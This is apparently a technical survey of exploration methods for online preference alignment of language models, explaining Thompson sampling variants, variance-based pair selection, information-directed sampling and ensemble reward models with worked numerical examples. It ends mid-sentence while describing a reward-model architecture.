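# Thompson Sampling for Exploration in the Preference Alignment of Language Models, Compared with Count-Based Bonuses

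## What has to be explored when a language model learns from comparisons?

Preference alignment is a stage of training that adjusts a language model toward the responses people prefer. It usually comes after the model has learned from a large body of text and from worked examples of good answers. People, or another model in their place, pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before training begins, while in online RLHF they keep collecting them during training, using responses written by the partly trained model.

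Online collection, unlike training on a fixed dataset, requires choosing which responses people should compare next. Each comparison provides information about the two responses in it and others like them. If the model never produces a certain kind of answer, people can't express a preference for it. Exploration is the deliberate search for responses worth comparing. Thompson sampling, introduced in 1933, draws one reward function at random from those that are plausible given the data, then chooses responses as if that function were true. Optimistic methods choose responses using the highest reward that the data still allow. Count-based bonuses implement optimism by adding reward for responses unlike those already seen.

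### The training loop

One round of online RLHF runs as follows.

1. A prompt $x$ comes in, from a stored collection or from a live user.
2. The language model, which this literature calls the policy $\pi$, generates two responses $y$ and $y'$. The probability that it generates $y$ is $\pi(y \mid x)$.
3. An annotator picks the better response, and the system stores the prompt with its winner and loser.
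4. An update changes the policy, either directly or by way of a reward model fitted to the stored labels. The next round uses the changed policy.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, ran this loop at Google DeepMind with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and 200,000 training prompts. They updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, with two responses and one choice per prompt. A larger model, trained on real human choices, stood in for the human annotators. They also ran an offline version, in which the initial policy writes every response, and a periodic version, which retrains from the start after every 400 batches. Frequent updating does not require a strategy for exploration. Their plain online version generates sixteen responses per prompt and submits two of them at random.

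Developers of current models use the loop too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a variant in which the current policy generates responses to each prompt, the developers score them, and the best and worst form one training pair. The developers used only this online method for the 8-billion-parameter model's preference training, but put the 70-billion-parameter model through an offline stage first.

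### From labels to a policy

Training needs some rule that connects labels to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every response a reward $r^*(x,y)$ that nobody observes directly and sets

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal reward each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. Developers fit a reward model by looking for the function $r$ that makes the observed winners most probable.

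The policy should then earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started, since a fitted reward is unreliable on responses unlike the training data. The standard objective therefore includes a KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before alignment. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ under $\pi$. A small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

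This objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rewrites the objective for each prompt as $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi_r$.

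When $\beta$ is small, the reward of a rare kind of answer can change the optimal policy almost completely. Suppose the reference policy gives a better kind of answer with probability 0.001, and that this answer earns a reward 1 higher than everything else. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives it 0.27% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential factor is about 22,000, and the optimal policy gives it 96% of the time.

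Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the need. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the policy's own log-ratio where the reward used to be and minimises, over the stored winners $y_w$ and losers $y_l$,

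$$-\log \sigma\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $h = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is DPO's implicit reward. Online DPO repeats this step as new comparisons come in, with no separate reward model.

All of this depends on Bradley–Terry, a strong assumption that rules out, for instance, cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, point out that under Bradley–Terry some training objectives have the same optimum whichever responses people compare. Exploration then affects only how fast training reaches that optimum. Without the assumption, exploration can change the optimum itself. They studied identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that does not rely on Bradley–Terry, and constructed a set of preferences with a consistent ranking from best to worst. Depending on which responses are compared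 most often, the trained policy can place the best response at any rank except the last.

### The loop as a dueling bandit, and what counts as a loss

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the outcomes of the actions it chose. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a contextual dueling bandit. In each round, the learner receives a context (the prompt), picks two actions (the responses), and finds out from the environment (the annotator) which one won. The learner is the language model together with any reward model trained alongside it.

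Regret measures the reward lost along the way. If $y_t^*$ is the best response to the prompt in round $t$, then

$$R_t = r^*(x_t, y_t^*) - \frac{r^*(x_t, y_t) + r^*(x_t, y_t')}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t.$$

If the best response has reward 2 and the annotator sees responses with rewards 1 and 0, the round's regret is 1.5, because the rewards shown average 0.5. Showing the best response twice would give zero regret but no information.

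Theorists often score the policy instead of the two displayed responses. For example, *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds up, over all rounds, the gap between the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective and the value that each round's policy achieves. A bound on that sum does not bound what users lose by seeing poor responses while the model is learning.

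Whether such losses matter depends on who is doing the comparing. Liu and colleagues separate two settings.

In the explore-and-exploit setting, the quality of every displayed response matters. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes asks a user to choose between two answers, and both should be good because the user came for help. Cumulative regret is therefore the right measure here.

In the best-policy setting, which the bandit literature calls best arm identification, only the quality of the final model matters. Developers who pay annotators are in this setting. They want a good model from as few labels as possible, and showing an annotator a bad response does no harm if the label helps train the model.

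### Uncertain rewards and noisy labels

To choose a useful comparison, a learner has to distinguish two reasons why it cannot predict a label. The first is noise, which would remain even if the learner knew the rewards exactly. Under Bradley–Terry, for example, a response with a reward advantage of 1 still loses 27% of its comparisons. Asghari and colleagues reproduce this noise with a simulated annotator that draws each choice at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. The second reason is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the reward that more data would remove.

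If annotators have already compared two equally good responses 10,000 times, the learner can estimate their 50% win rates to within about one percentage point, but the next label is still as unpredictable as the first. A reward model might also predict 50% for an unfamiliar kind of response that nobody has compared with anything, because it has no evidence. A single reward estimate gives the same number in both cases, and a learner that sought out predictions near 50% would keep requesting labels on the first pair. Thompson sampling and optimism both need a representation of which rewards remain plausible, which a single estimate doesn't provide.

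*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward model that separates uncertainty about rewards from annotator noise. The model takes a random index as an extra input, and different indices produce different reward functions. Differences in the rewards these functions assign to a response represent uncertainty about its reward. Annotator noise is represented by the random draw of each label.

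### How passive exploration fails

Dwaracherla and colleagues use "passive exploration" to mean the standard practice of drawing both responses from the language model without considering what is uncertain. In their version, they sample one response, then keep sampling until they get a different one.

If the model produces the better kind of answer with probability 0.001 per sample, that answer appears twice on average in a thousand pairs, which contain 2,000 samples. The chance that it never appears is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 13.5%. Even when it appears, it may not win. If its reward advantage is 1 and it enters two comparisons, it loses both about 7% of the time.

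An unlucky early loss can then go uncorrected, because the policy almost stops producing the answer that needs more comparisons. Suppose the fitted reward, after such a loss, puts the answer 0.3 below the alternatives. With $\beta = 0.1$, the updated policy divides the answer's odds by about 20, and the next thousand pairs contain it 0.1 times on average.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved that online DPO can go many rounds in which every policy it produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective. Their example has a single prompt with two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a reference policy under which this failure lasts for the first $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ does. That is only 6 rounds at $\beta = 0.05$, but about 260 at 0.02 and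 about 134,000 at 0.01. The failure occurs because the reference policy hardly ever produces the better response. Sampling from the latest policy does not help, because that policy hardly ever produces it either.

That is a worst case, and other results are more favourable to passive sampling. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that acts on its current estimates and compares one response from the learned policy with one from the reference policy. Its regret on the KL-penalised objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the closed-form solution shows that an optimal policy can raise or lower the reference policy's probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so the reference policy already gives some coverage of every response worth finding. The same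 factor appears in the regret bound, where it is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. The two theorems therefore do not conflict. Passive sampling is enough when the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that already gives good answers occasionally, but the guarantee loses its practical value when $\beta$ is small.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee for greedy learning on a less demanding measure, which scores only the response that the fitted reward model ranks first. The total loss on this measure stays bounded however long training runs. The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by some fixed margin, and that every reward function the learner considers has such a margin between its top response and the rest. This is a strong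 assumption for free text, where two responses may differ only by a comma.

Kang also notes that a KL-penalised policy can only reweight responses to which the reference policy already gives positive probability. This constrains a language model very little, because ordinary sampling gives almost any text some positive probability. The practical limit on learning is how rarely a good response appears.

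### Where exploration can enter

A developer can address the problem of rare answers at two points in the loop. The first is between generation and labelling. Dwaracherla and colleagues have a fixed language model generate 100 candidates per prompt, and an exploration rule picks two to compare. Over 1,000 prompts, that makes 100,000 samples, which contain a one-in-a-thousand answer about 100 times, compared with about twice under passive exploration, for the same 1,000 labels. The rule still has to pick that answer out, and generating so many candidates takes more computation. The trade-off looks worthwhile where human labels cost far more than generated text.

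A method that selects among candidate answers cannot choose one that was never sampled. If an answer has a probability of one in a billion, 100,000 samples will almost certainly miss it. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to methods that train only the reward model, because those methods draw every candidate from a policy that doesn't change.

The second place is the update, where a developer can change what the policy generates. Xie and colleagues and Bai and colleagues add a bonus to the DPO objective so that training moves probability toward responses the data have covered poorly. Bai and colleagues illustrate the need with an extreme case: if a policy always gives the same response to a prompt, further rounds would add nothing to the coverage of the data.

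A system can act on both the choice of candidates and the policy. Liu and colleagues use Thompson sampling to choose among candidates from a policy that keeps learning, and they also train that policy on labels from their own reward models. Still, in these works Thompson sampling acts mainly on the choice of candidates, while the count-based bonus acts on the policy. When one method outperforms the other in an experiment, some of the difference may come from where each method acts.

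## How does Thompson sampling choose which two responses to compare?

Thompson sampling began as a rule for choosing one action at a time. In a 1933 paper, William R. Thompson asked how likely it is that one unknown probability exceeds another, given a sample from each. A doctor with a few results for each of two treatments faces that question, and also has to decide which treatment to give the next patient. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, traces bandit models of clinical trials back to Thompson.

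### One draw, one action

The rule needs a posterior, which is a probability distribution over reward functions that gives more weight to functions that explain the stored labels well. Writing $\mathcal{D}$ for the labels so far, the single-action rule is

$$r \sim p(r \mid \mathcal{D}), \qquad y = \arg\max_{b}\, r(x,b).$$

The learner acts on a single draw, so it picks each response with the posterior probability that the response is best, without calculating those probabilities. When there are few labels, the draws differ and the learner tries different responses. As labels accumulate, the draws get closer to the true reward and the learner's choices vary less.

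Suppose a prompt has three candidate responses, A, B and C, whose rewards have posterior means 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0 and standard deviations 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. For simplicity, assume the rewards are independent and normally distributed. A has the highest mean and a fairly certain reward, while B has a slightly lower mean but could be much better than A. Across draws, B's reward minus A's has mean −0.2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1^2+0.6^2} \approx 0.61$, so B's sampled reward is higher than A's about 37% of the time. C has the highest sampled reward about twice in a million draws. Thompson sampling picks the response with the highest sampled reward, so it picks A about 63% of the time and B about 37%.

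An optimistic rule that adds one standard deviation to each mean scores the responses 1.1, 1.4 and 0.2, so it picks B. Until new labels change the estimates, the rule here picks B with any bonus above 0.4 standard deviations and A with any smaller one. Thompson sampling has no such multiplier to set, though the width of the prior also affects how much it explores. Its choices also shift gradually. If B's mean stays at 0.8 while its standard deviation falls to 0.2, the learner picks B 19% of the time.

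### Why a comparison needs a second choice

An annotator needs two responses to state a preference, so the learner must choose a second response to compare with A. Applying the same rule again can select A a second time, and comparing A with itself gives the learner no information.

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, point out that a learner can't rule out comparing an action with itself, since zero regret requires showing the best action twice. But it should avoid getting stuck comparing any other action with itself.

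The algorithm chooses from a fixed set of actions and records how often each has beaten each of the others. For every pair, a beta distribution represents the plausible values of the probability that one action beats the other. If an action has three wins and one loss against a rival, for example, its sampled win probability is above one half in 81% of draws. Each round then works as follows.

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on every win probability, and count how many rivals each action would beat if those bounds were true. Keep only the actions with the highest count.
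2. Draw a win probability for every pair. The first choice is the remaining action that beats the most rivals in this draw.
3. Draw again, independently, the probability that each other action beats the first choice. Give the first choice a probability of 1/2 against itself. The second choice is the action with the highest value, leaving out any that the data already show, with high confidence, to be better than the first.

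If every other response's newly sampled probability of beating the first choice is below 1/2, Thompson sampling compares the first choice with itself. This happens more often as evidence builds up that no other response beats it.

Double Thompson sampling takes its confidence bounds from optimistic methods, so even the original version is a hybrid. Wu and Liu illustrate why the bounds are needed with an example in which one action beats every other action, but only 50.1% of the time, and a second action always beats every action except the first. In a random draw, the second action often appears to beat more rivals than the first does, so without the bounds the learner could keep choosing it for a long time.

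According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the algorithm breaks ties at random and so tends to explore all the potential winners, which makes its regret grow with how many there are. Wu and Liu's enhanced version breaks ties by estimated regret instead. A prompt can have many answers that are about equally good, so near-ties are probably common in language model alignment.

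### Double Thompson sampling with a language model

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, object that Wu and Liu's algorithm relies on a record of wins for every pair, which is of little use when each prompt brings new responses. They instead put the posterior over a reward function, so that a label on one response also changes the estimates for similar ones. They draw two reward functions independently and compare the responses that each scores highest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response most likely to beat any opponent is the one with the highest reward, so this method keeps much of Wu and Liu's idea.

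Li and colleagues allow the two choices to be the same response, but Dwaracherla and colleagues do not. They use a separate draw to pick each response from 100 candidates and, if the picks match, repeat the second draw until they get a different response. After a set number of failed attempts, they choose the second response uniformly at random. Wu and Liu's algorithm does not redraw.

In the example, two independent draws pick the same response in about 53% of rounds, usually A. With the redraw, nearly every round compares A with B. In general, if $\alpha_i$ is the posterior probability that response $i$ is best, then

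$$P(\text{second} = j \mid \text{first} = i) = \frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_i} \qquad (j \neq i),$$

leaving aside the limit on attempts. However certain the learner becomes about the leader, the second response is always a rival.

That is an advantage when only the final model matters, but when users read both responses, it adds regret that Wu and Liu's version avoids. If A is the best response and B is 0.2 worse, every comparison between them adds 0.1 to the regret, even after the learner has become sure of A. A deployed system could avoid this by showing only one response once the draws nearly always agree.

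### Comparisons identify only differences

The example gave each response its own reward and uncertainty, but comparisons can't determine the rewards separately. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between rewards, so however many labels are collected, only the prior constrains the overall level of the rewards for A, B and C.

A shift that applies to every response doesn't affect Thompson sampling, because it leaves the ranking in each draw unchanged. Suppose the posterior in the example also includes a common shift with a standard deviation of 5. The learner still picks A 63% of the time and B 37%. The optimistic rule, however, switches from B to A, because the standard deviations of A and B are now about 5.00 and 5.04 and the bonuses almost cancel. The optimistic methods for dueling bandits that Li and colleagues compare with their own avoid this error by computing the bonus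 from the difference between two responses' features.

Li and colleagues also use reward differences, but to modify the posterior. They cite an earlier finding that standard Thompson sampling has suboptimal worst-case regret for linear rewards, and that adding a "Feel-Good" term fixes this. In their version, each reward function has a margin for each past round, which is the highest score it gives any response minus its score for the response that the other draw chose. The function's weight is multiplied by $e^{\mu m}$, where $m$ is the sum of those margins and $\mu$ is a setting. With $\mu = 0.1$, a function whose margins total 10 more than another's gets a multiplier about 2.7 times as large. Setting $\mu$ to zero gives standard Thompson sampling. With a positive $\mu$, the learner still acts on a random draw, but from a distribution that favours more optimistic reward functions.

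### The ideal algorithm of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues described an idealized Thompson sampling algorithm for language models that ignores limits on computation. It has two versions, which differ only in how they choose the second response.

1. Begin with no labels, only a prior over reward functions.
2. In each round, receive a prompt $x_t$.
3. Draw a reward function $r$ from the posterior. The first response $y_t$ is the text with the highest $r(x_t, y)$ among all possible texts.
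4. In the explore-and-exploit setting, draw another reward function and take its best text as the second response $y_t'$. Repeat until $y_t'$ differs from $y_t$.
5. In the best-policy setting, replace step 4 with variance selection, which chooses
$$y_t' = \arg\max_{b}\ \mathrm{Var}_{r \sim p(r \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[\sigma\big(r(x_t,y_t) - r(x_t,b)\big)\big].$$
6. Ask the annotator which response is better, store the winner and loser, and update the posterior.

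In step 4, each response scores highest under some plausible reward function, so a live user sees two responses that were both chosen to be good. In step 5, a paid annotator may see a poor second response.

The variance in step 5 measures epistemic uncertainty about which response would win, not annotator noise. If half of the plausible reward functions give the first response a 20% chance of winning and half give it 80%, the standard deviation is 0.3, and a label helps distinguish the two halves. A response compared with itself has zero variance, so step 5 needs no redraw to avoid identical pairs.

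Liu and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can run this algorithm as written. Drawing from a true posterior is intractable for reward models built on large transformers, and so is finding the best of all possible texts. A posterior over rewards is also not a language model, so it can't generate the answers users want. Their practical version represents the posterior with an ensemble of reward models and searches among 20 responses from the current policy. Each draw therefore yields only the best of those 20 responses, and a different 20 might have included a better one.

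### Slow learning near certainty

Liu and colleagues justify the separate rule for annotators with a result from Russo, who studied how quickly a learner can identify the best of several options. In Russo's setting, the learner measures one option at a time and sees a noisy score.

Ordinary Thompson sampling slows down as it nears the answer. If the posterior gives one option a 95% chance of being best, the learner tries anything else only about once in 20 rounds, yet it needs measurements of the other options to raise the 95% to 99%. For a rough calculation of the rate, let $\varepsilon$ be the posterior probability that one of the other options is best. The learner measures those options with probability $\varepsilon$ per round, so $\log \varepsilon$ falls at a rate proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/n$ after $n$ rounds. If the learner instead always gives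 the other options half its measurements, $\log \varepsilon$ falls at a steady rate and $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially. Russo proves this contrast between polynomial and exponential rates.

Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, draws a leader and measures it with some probability, such as one half. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until a different option comes up and measures that challenger instead. In a simulation with five options whose success rates ranged from 10% to 50%, ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more measurements than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%. The two were about equally fast at reaching low confidence levels.

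*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to a wider class of problems and showed that the learner can use the option with the best average so far as the leader, instead of drawing it at random. In the running example, that leader is always A.

This result supports step 5 less directly than Liu and colleagues suggest. When the learner is 95% confident in the leader, two independent draws without a redraw both pick it in about 90% of rounds, so the problem does arise there. But step 4 includes a redraw that finds a challenger in the same way as Russo's remedy, so each comparison includes both the leader and a challenger. Russo's theory also concerns a fixed set of options that the learner can measure repeatedly, whereas a language model keeps receiving new prompts.

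A better argument for step 5 is that a posterior draw picks the challenger by its chance of being best, regardless of how much we would learn from the comparison. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.1. D has a 36% chance of being better than A, close to B's 37%, so after a first draw of A, the redraw picks D about 40% of the time. But A and D are nearly evenly matched under most plausible reward functions, so the standard deviation of A's win probability is only about 0.035 against D, compared with 0.14 against B. Variance selection would pick B every time, and B is also the response that could turn out to be much better than A.

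### Choosing both responses for their variance

A learner can also drop the first Thompson draw. Dwaracherla and colleagues' infomax method calculates the variance of the win probability for every pair of candidates and submits the pair with the largest variance. Asghari and colleagues apply the same rule to sixteen responses per prompt, which form 120 possible pairs.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about water in food expresses positive or negative sentiment. Among the sixteen answers, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Comparing the first pair would reveal at most a preference about wording, while comparing the second gives information about which answer is right. This example uses the reward model's initial parameters, and the selected pair can change as labels come in.

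The choice of pair also depends on which quantity's variance is used. In one of their comparison methods, Liu and colleagues choose the pair whose reward difference has the highest variance, without passing that difference through the logistic function. For the original three responses, the two measures lead to different pairs.

| Pair | Average expected reward | Variance of reward difference | Standard deviation of win probability |
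|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The reward difference varies most between B and C, so that version compares B with C, even though C has almost no chance of being best. The win probability varies most between A and B. It varies less between B and C because B probably beats C whatever its exact reward, and the logistic curve is flatter when one response is likely to win, so the same uncertainty about rewards has less effect on the predicted label.

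Even when infomax uses the win probability, it can still choose poor responses. Suppose the original three responses are joined by two poor ones, E and F, each with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.7. Each has less than one chance in 400 of being better than A. But E and F are evenly matched on average and very uncertain, so the win probability between them has a standard deviation of about 0.21, the highest of any pair, and infomax would choose them for comparison. Double Thompson sampling with the redraw would include either of them in only about 1% of rounds. Dwaracherla and colleagues also object that infomax may use labels to refine the reward estimate of a response that earlier feedback has already shown to be poor. Such labels are not always wasted, since they can improve the reward model's estimates for other prompts.

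Selecting both responses by variance is no longer Thompson sampling, because the learner never draws one reward function and acts as if it were true. It still needs a posterior, but it uses the whole spread of plausible rewards. Given the same candidates and posterior, it always picks the same pair. Step 5 of the ideal algorithm combines the two methods, picking the first response by a Thompson draw and the second by variance. In the example, it compares A with B whichever of them the draw picks.

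### Putting a price on information

Information-directed sampling weighs expected reward against expected information. Russo and Van Roy (2014) introduced it in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* for problems with one action per round. It minimises the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. The information gain is the mutual information between the identity of the best action and the next observation, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which action is best. An action with expected regret 0.1 and gain 0.04 has a ratio of 0.25. One with regret 0.2 and gain 0.2 has a ratio of 0.2, so it ranks higher despite its greater regret.

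Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapted the idea to comparisons, using a sum in place of the ratio:

$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_t\big[V_\pi\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\, I_t^{\pi}(\chi;\, \text{data from round } t).$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, averaged over the posterior, and $I$ is mutual information. The learning target $\chi$ is what the learner gathers information about, which can be the whole environment or, when that is too complex, a simplified substitute. The setting $\lambda$ fixes how much reward the learner will give up for information. When $\lambda = 0$, the learner maximises expected reward. The data in the formula include the rewards behind each response as well as the preference label, although the learner receives only the label.

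In the running example, a rule of this kind would show A twice when $\lambda$ is small, because that pair has the highest expected reward, 1.0. It would switch to A and B, whose average reward is 0.9, once the label was worth more than 0.1 in reward. Showing E and F would lose 2.0 in reward, so the rule would choose them only if information were very valuable, whereas Infomax ignores this loss.

Qi and colleagues group their method with Thompson sampling under the name "posterior sampling", since both treat the environment as random and update a posterior. But the two methods choose policies differently. Thompson sampling treats a single posterior draw as true and explores because its draws vary, without measuring information. The learner in the formula above averages over the posterior and explicitly rewards information.

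Asghari and colleagues call their method "information-directed exploration", a name that can mislead because the method selects pairs without a term for expected reward. This corresponds to keeping only the information half of Qi and colleagues' objective and replacing mutual information with the variance of the win probability.

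## How can a language model represent uncertainty about its reward?

Any practical version of Thompson sampling for a language model has to approximate both the draw from the posterior and the search for the best response.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior over a reward model's weights $\theta$:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(\theta) \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in \mathcal{D}} \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

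The right-hand side is easy to evaluate for one setting of the weights, by running the model over the stored comparisons. Drawing from the posterior is much harder, because it requires knowing how that value compares with the values at all other settings, and a large transformer has billions of weights. The posterior has an exact formula for a linear model with normally distributed noise, but not for a transformer, because a transformer's output is a nonlinear function of its weights.

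Finding the best response is just as hard. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Menet, Terzić and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program can follow a gradient toward the maximum in a continuous space, but that large discrete spaces have no gradient.

### An index in place of a posterior

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the kind of network that Dwaracherla and colleagues use, whose random index avoids the need to compute a posterior over weights. An epistemic neural network adds this index, $z$, as an input to an ordinary reward model $r_\theta(x,y)$, giving $r_\theta(x,y,z)$. The epistemic index comes from a fixed distribution, such as a standard normal or a uniform choice from a list, and sampling it stands in for one draw from the posterior. The learner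 has to keep $z$ fixed while it scores all the candidates for a prompt. Otherwise the scores would come from different functions, and a shift that one function applies to every response would no longer cancel when the scores are compared.

The functions also have to disagree in the right places, and accuracy on single labels doesn't test this. Suppose a reward model predicts 50% for a pair of responses, and two annotators label the pair independently. If the rewards are known to be equal, the annotators agree half the time. If half the indices put the first response 3 ahead and the other half put it 3 behind, the model should expect them to agree about 91% of the time, because the first label nearly settles which half is right. The joint prediction for two labels $c_1$ and $c_2$ is

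$$P(c_1, c_2) = \int P(dz)\; p(c_1 \mid z)\; p(c_2 \mid z).$$

Osband and colleagues prove that a network can predict single labels well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, while good joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions.

Dwaracherla and colleagues used joint prediction to check their reward model. After 40,000 labels, the model predicted single labels about as well as a model without an index, but its joint predictions were much better. They repeated queries within each test batch because two random queries usually have so little in common that a joint prediction reveals nothing beyond what the single predictions show.

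Their model is an ensemble, the simplest kind of epistemic network. It consists of $K$ reward functions, and $z$ selects one of them. A small ensemble approximates a posterior only coarsely. If a response has a 3% chance of being best, then even with ten members drawn independently from the true posterior, there is a 74% chance that none ranks it first. In that case, Thompson sampling cannot pick it first until training changes the members. With 100 members, the chance that none ranks it first falls to 5%.

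The same problem affects the redraw that finds a second response. If the leading response has a 95% chance of being best, all ten members rank it first about 60% of the time, and redrawing then never produces a different one. Dwaracherla and colleagues' method picks a response at random after 30 failed attempts, so the annotator may not see a plausible rival. Still, they found that the gains from a larger ensemble levelled off at around ten members.

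### Why ensemble members need different priors

An ensemble is useful for exploration only if its members disagree where data are missing. But all of them learn from the same labels, and ordinary training can remove the disagreement. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features of a response, its politeness and whether it includes a worked example. If no stored comparison involves a worked example, the labels provide no information about the second weight. Standard training adds a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero, so the second weight becomes zero in every member, whatever its initial value, and the ensemble has no uncertainty about the untested feature.

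Pulling each member toward its own initial weights prevents this. If three members start with second weights of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, they keep those values until someone compares a worked example with a response that lacks one. The first member favours worked examples, so drawing it makes an annotator more likely to see one.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a similar failure in neural networks. If an agent has only ever received rewards of zero, every member of its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations the agent has never encountered. Giving each member a different resample of the data doesn't help, because every resample contains only rewards of zero.

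Their solution is to add a fixed random network $p_k$, called a prior function, to each trained network $g_k$:

$$r_k(x,y) = g_k(x,y) + p_k(x,y).$$

Training adjusts $g_k$ so that the sum fits the data. Where there are data, $g_k$ compensates for $p_k$ and the members agree. Elsewhere, $g_k$ need not compensate, so the members can continue to differ.

For linear models with normal noise, they prove that this method gives exact posterior draws, provided each member also trains on its own noisy copy of the data. Suppose, for example, that a model has a single unknown weight with a standard normal prior, and that one measurement of the weight, with noise variance 1, is 2. The exact posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. A member draws a prior weight $\tilde\theta$ and a noisy copy $\tilde y$ of the measurement, then minimises $(\tilde y - \theta)^2 + (\tilde\theta - \theta)^2$. The solution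 is $(\tilde y + \tilde\theta)/2$, which also has mean 1 and variance 1/2.

The added noise matters more as data accumulate. After $n$ measurements, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$. If the members all train on the same unaltered data, their standard deviation is only $1/(n+1)$. After 99 measurements, their standard deviation is 0.01 when it should be 0.1. If the uncertainties in the previous section's example were ten times too small, Thompson sampling would pick B in about 0.05% of draws instead of 37%.

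Dwaracherla and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Asghari and colleagues do not include this noise in the training losses they give for their ensembles. Networks trained on random batches may keep more variation than the linear calculation suggests. But the calculation gives a reason to expect their ensembles to represent uncertainty better for untried kinds of response than for kinds with a moderate number of labels.

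In their reinforcement learning experiments, Osband and colleagues found that fixed prior functions worked significantly better than pulling ensemble members toward random initial weights. They suggest this is because a network has far more weights than outputs, and its initial weights also affect how well it trains. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) also found prior functions crucial for improving on the joint predictions of plain ensembles. However, that benchmark drew its prior functions from the same process that generated its data, and nobody knows the process that generates human preferences. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead tried three values for the scale of their ensemble's outputs, which controls how much the members differ, and kept the one that performed best.

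### Small heads on a shared backbone

Training a hundred separate nine-billion-parameter reward models would take far too much compute. The members of these ensembles therefore share a backbone, which is a transformer without its final word-predicting layer. The backbone turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and small networks called heads each turn the embedding into a reward.

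Asghari and colleagues' reward model starts from the same Gemma model as their policy and has an index $Z$ that runs from 0 to 100. At $Z = 0$, a single head with two hidden layers of 1,024 units gives a point estimate, meaning one reward with no uncertainty attached. For any other $Z$, the model adds the outputs of two networks:

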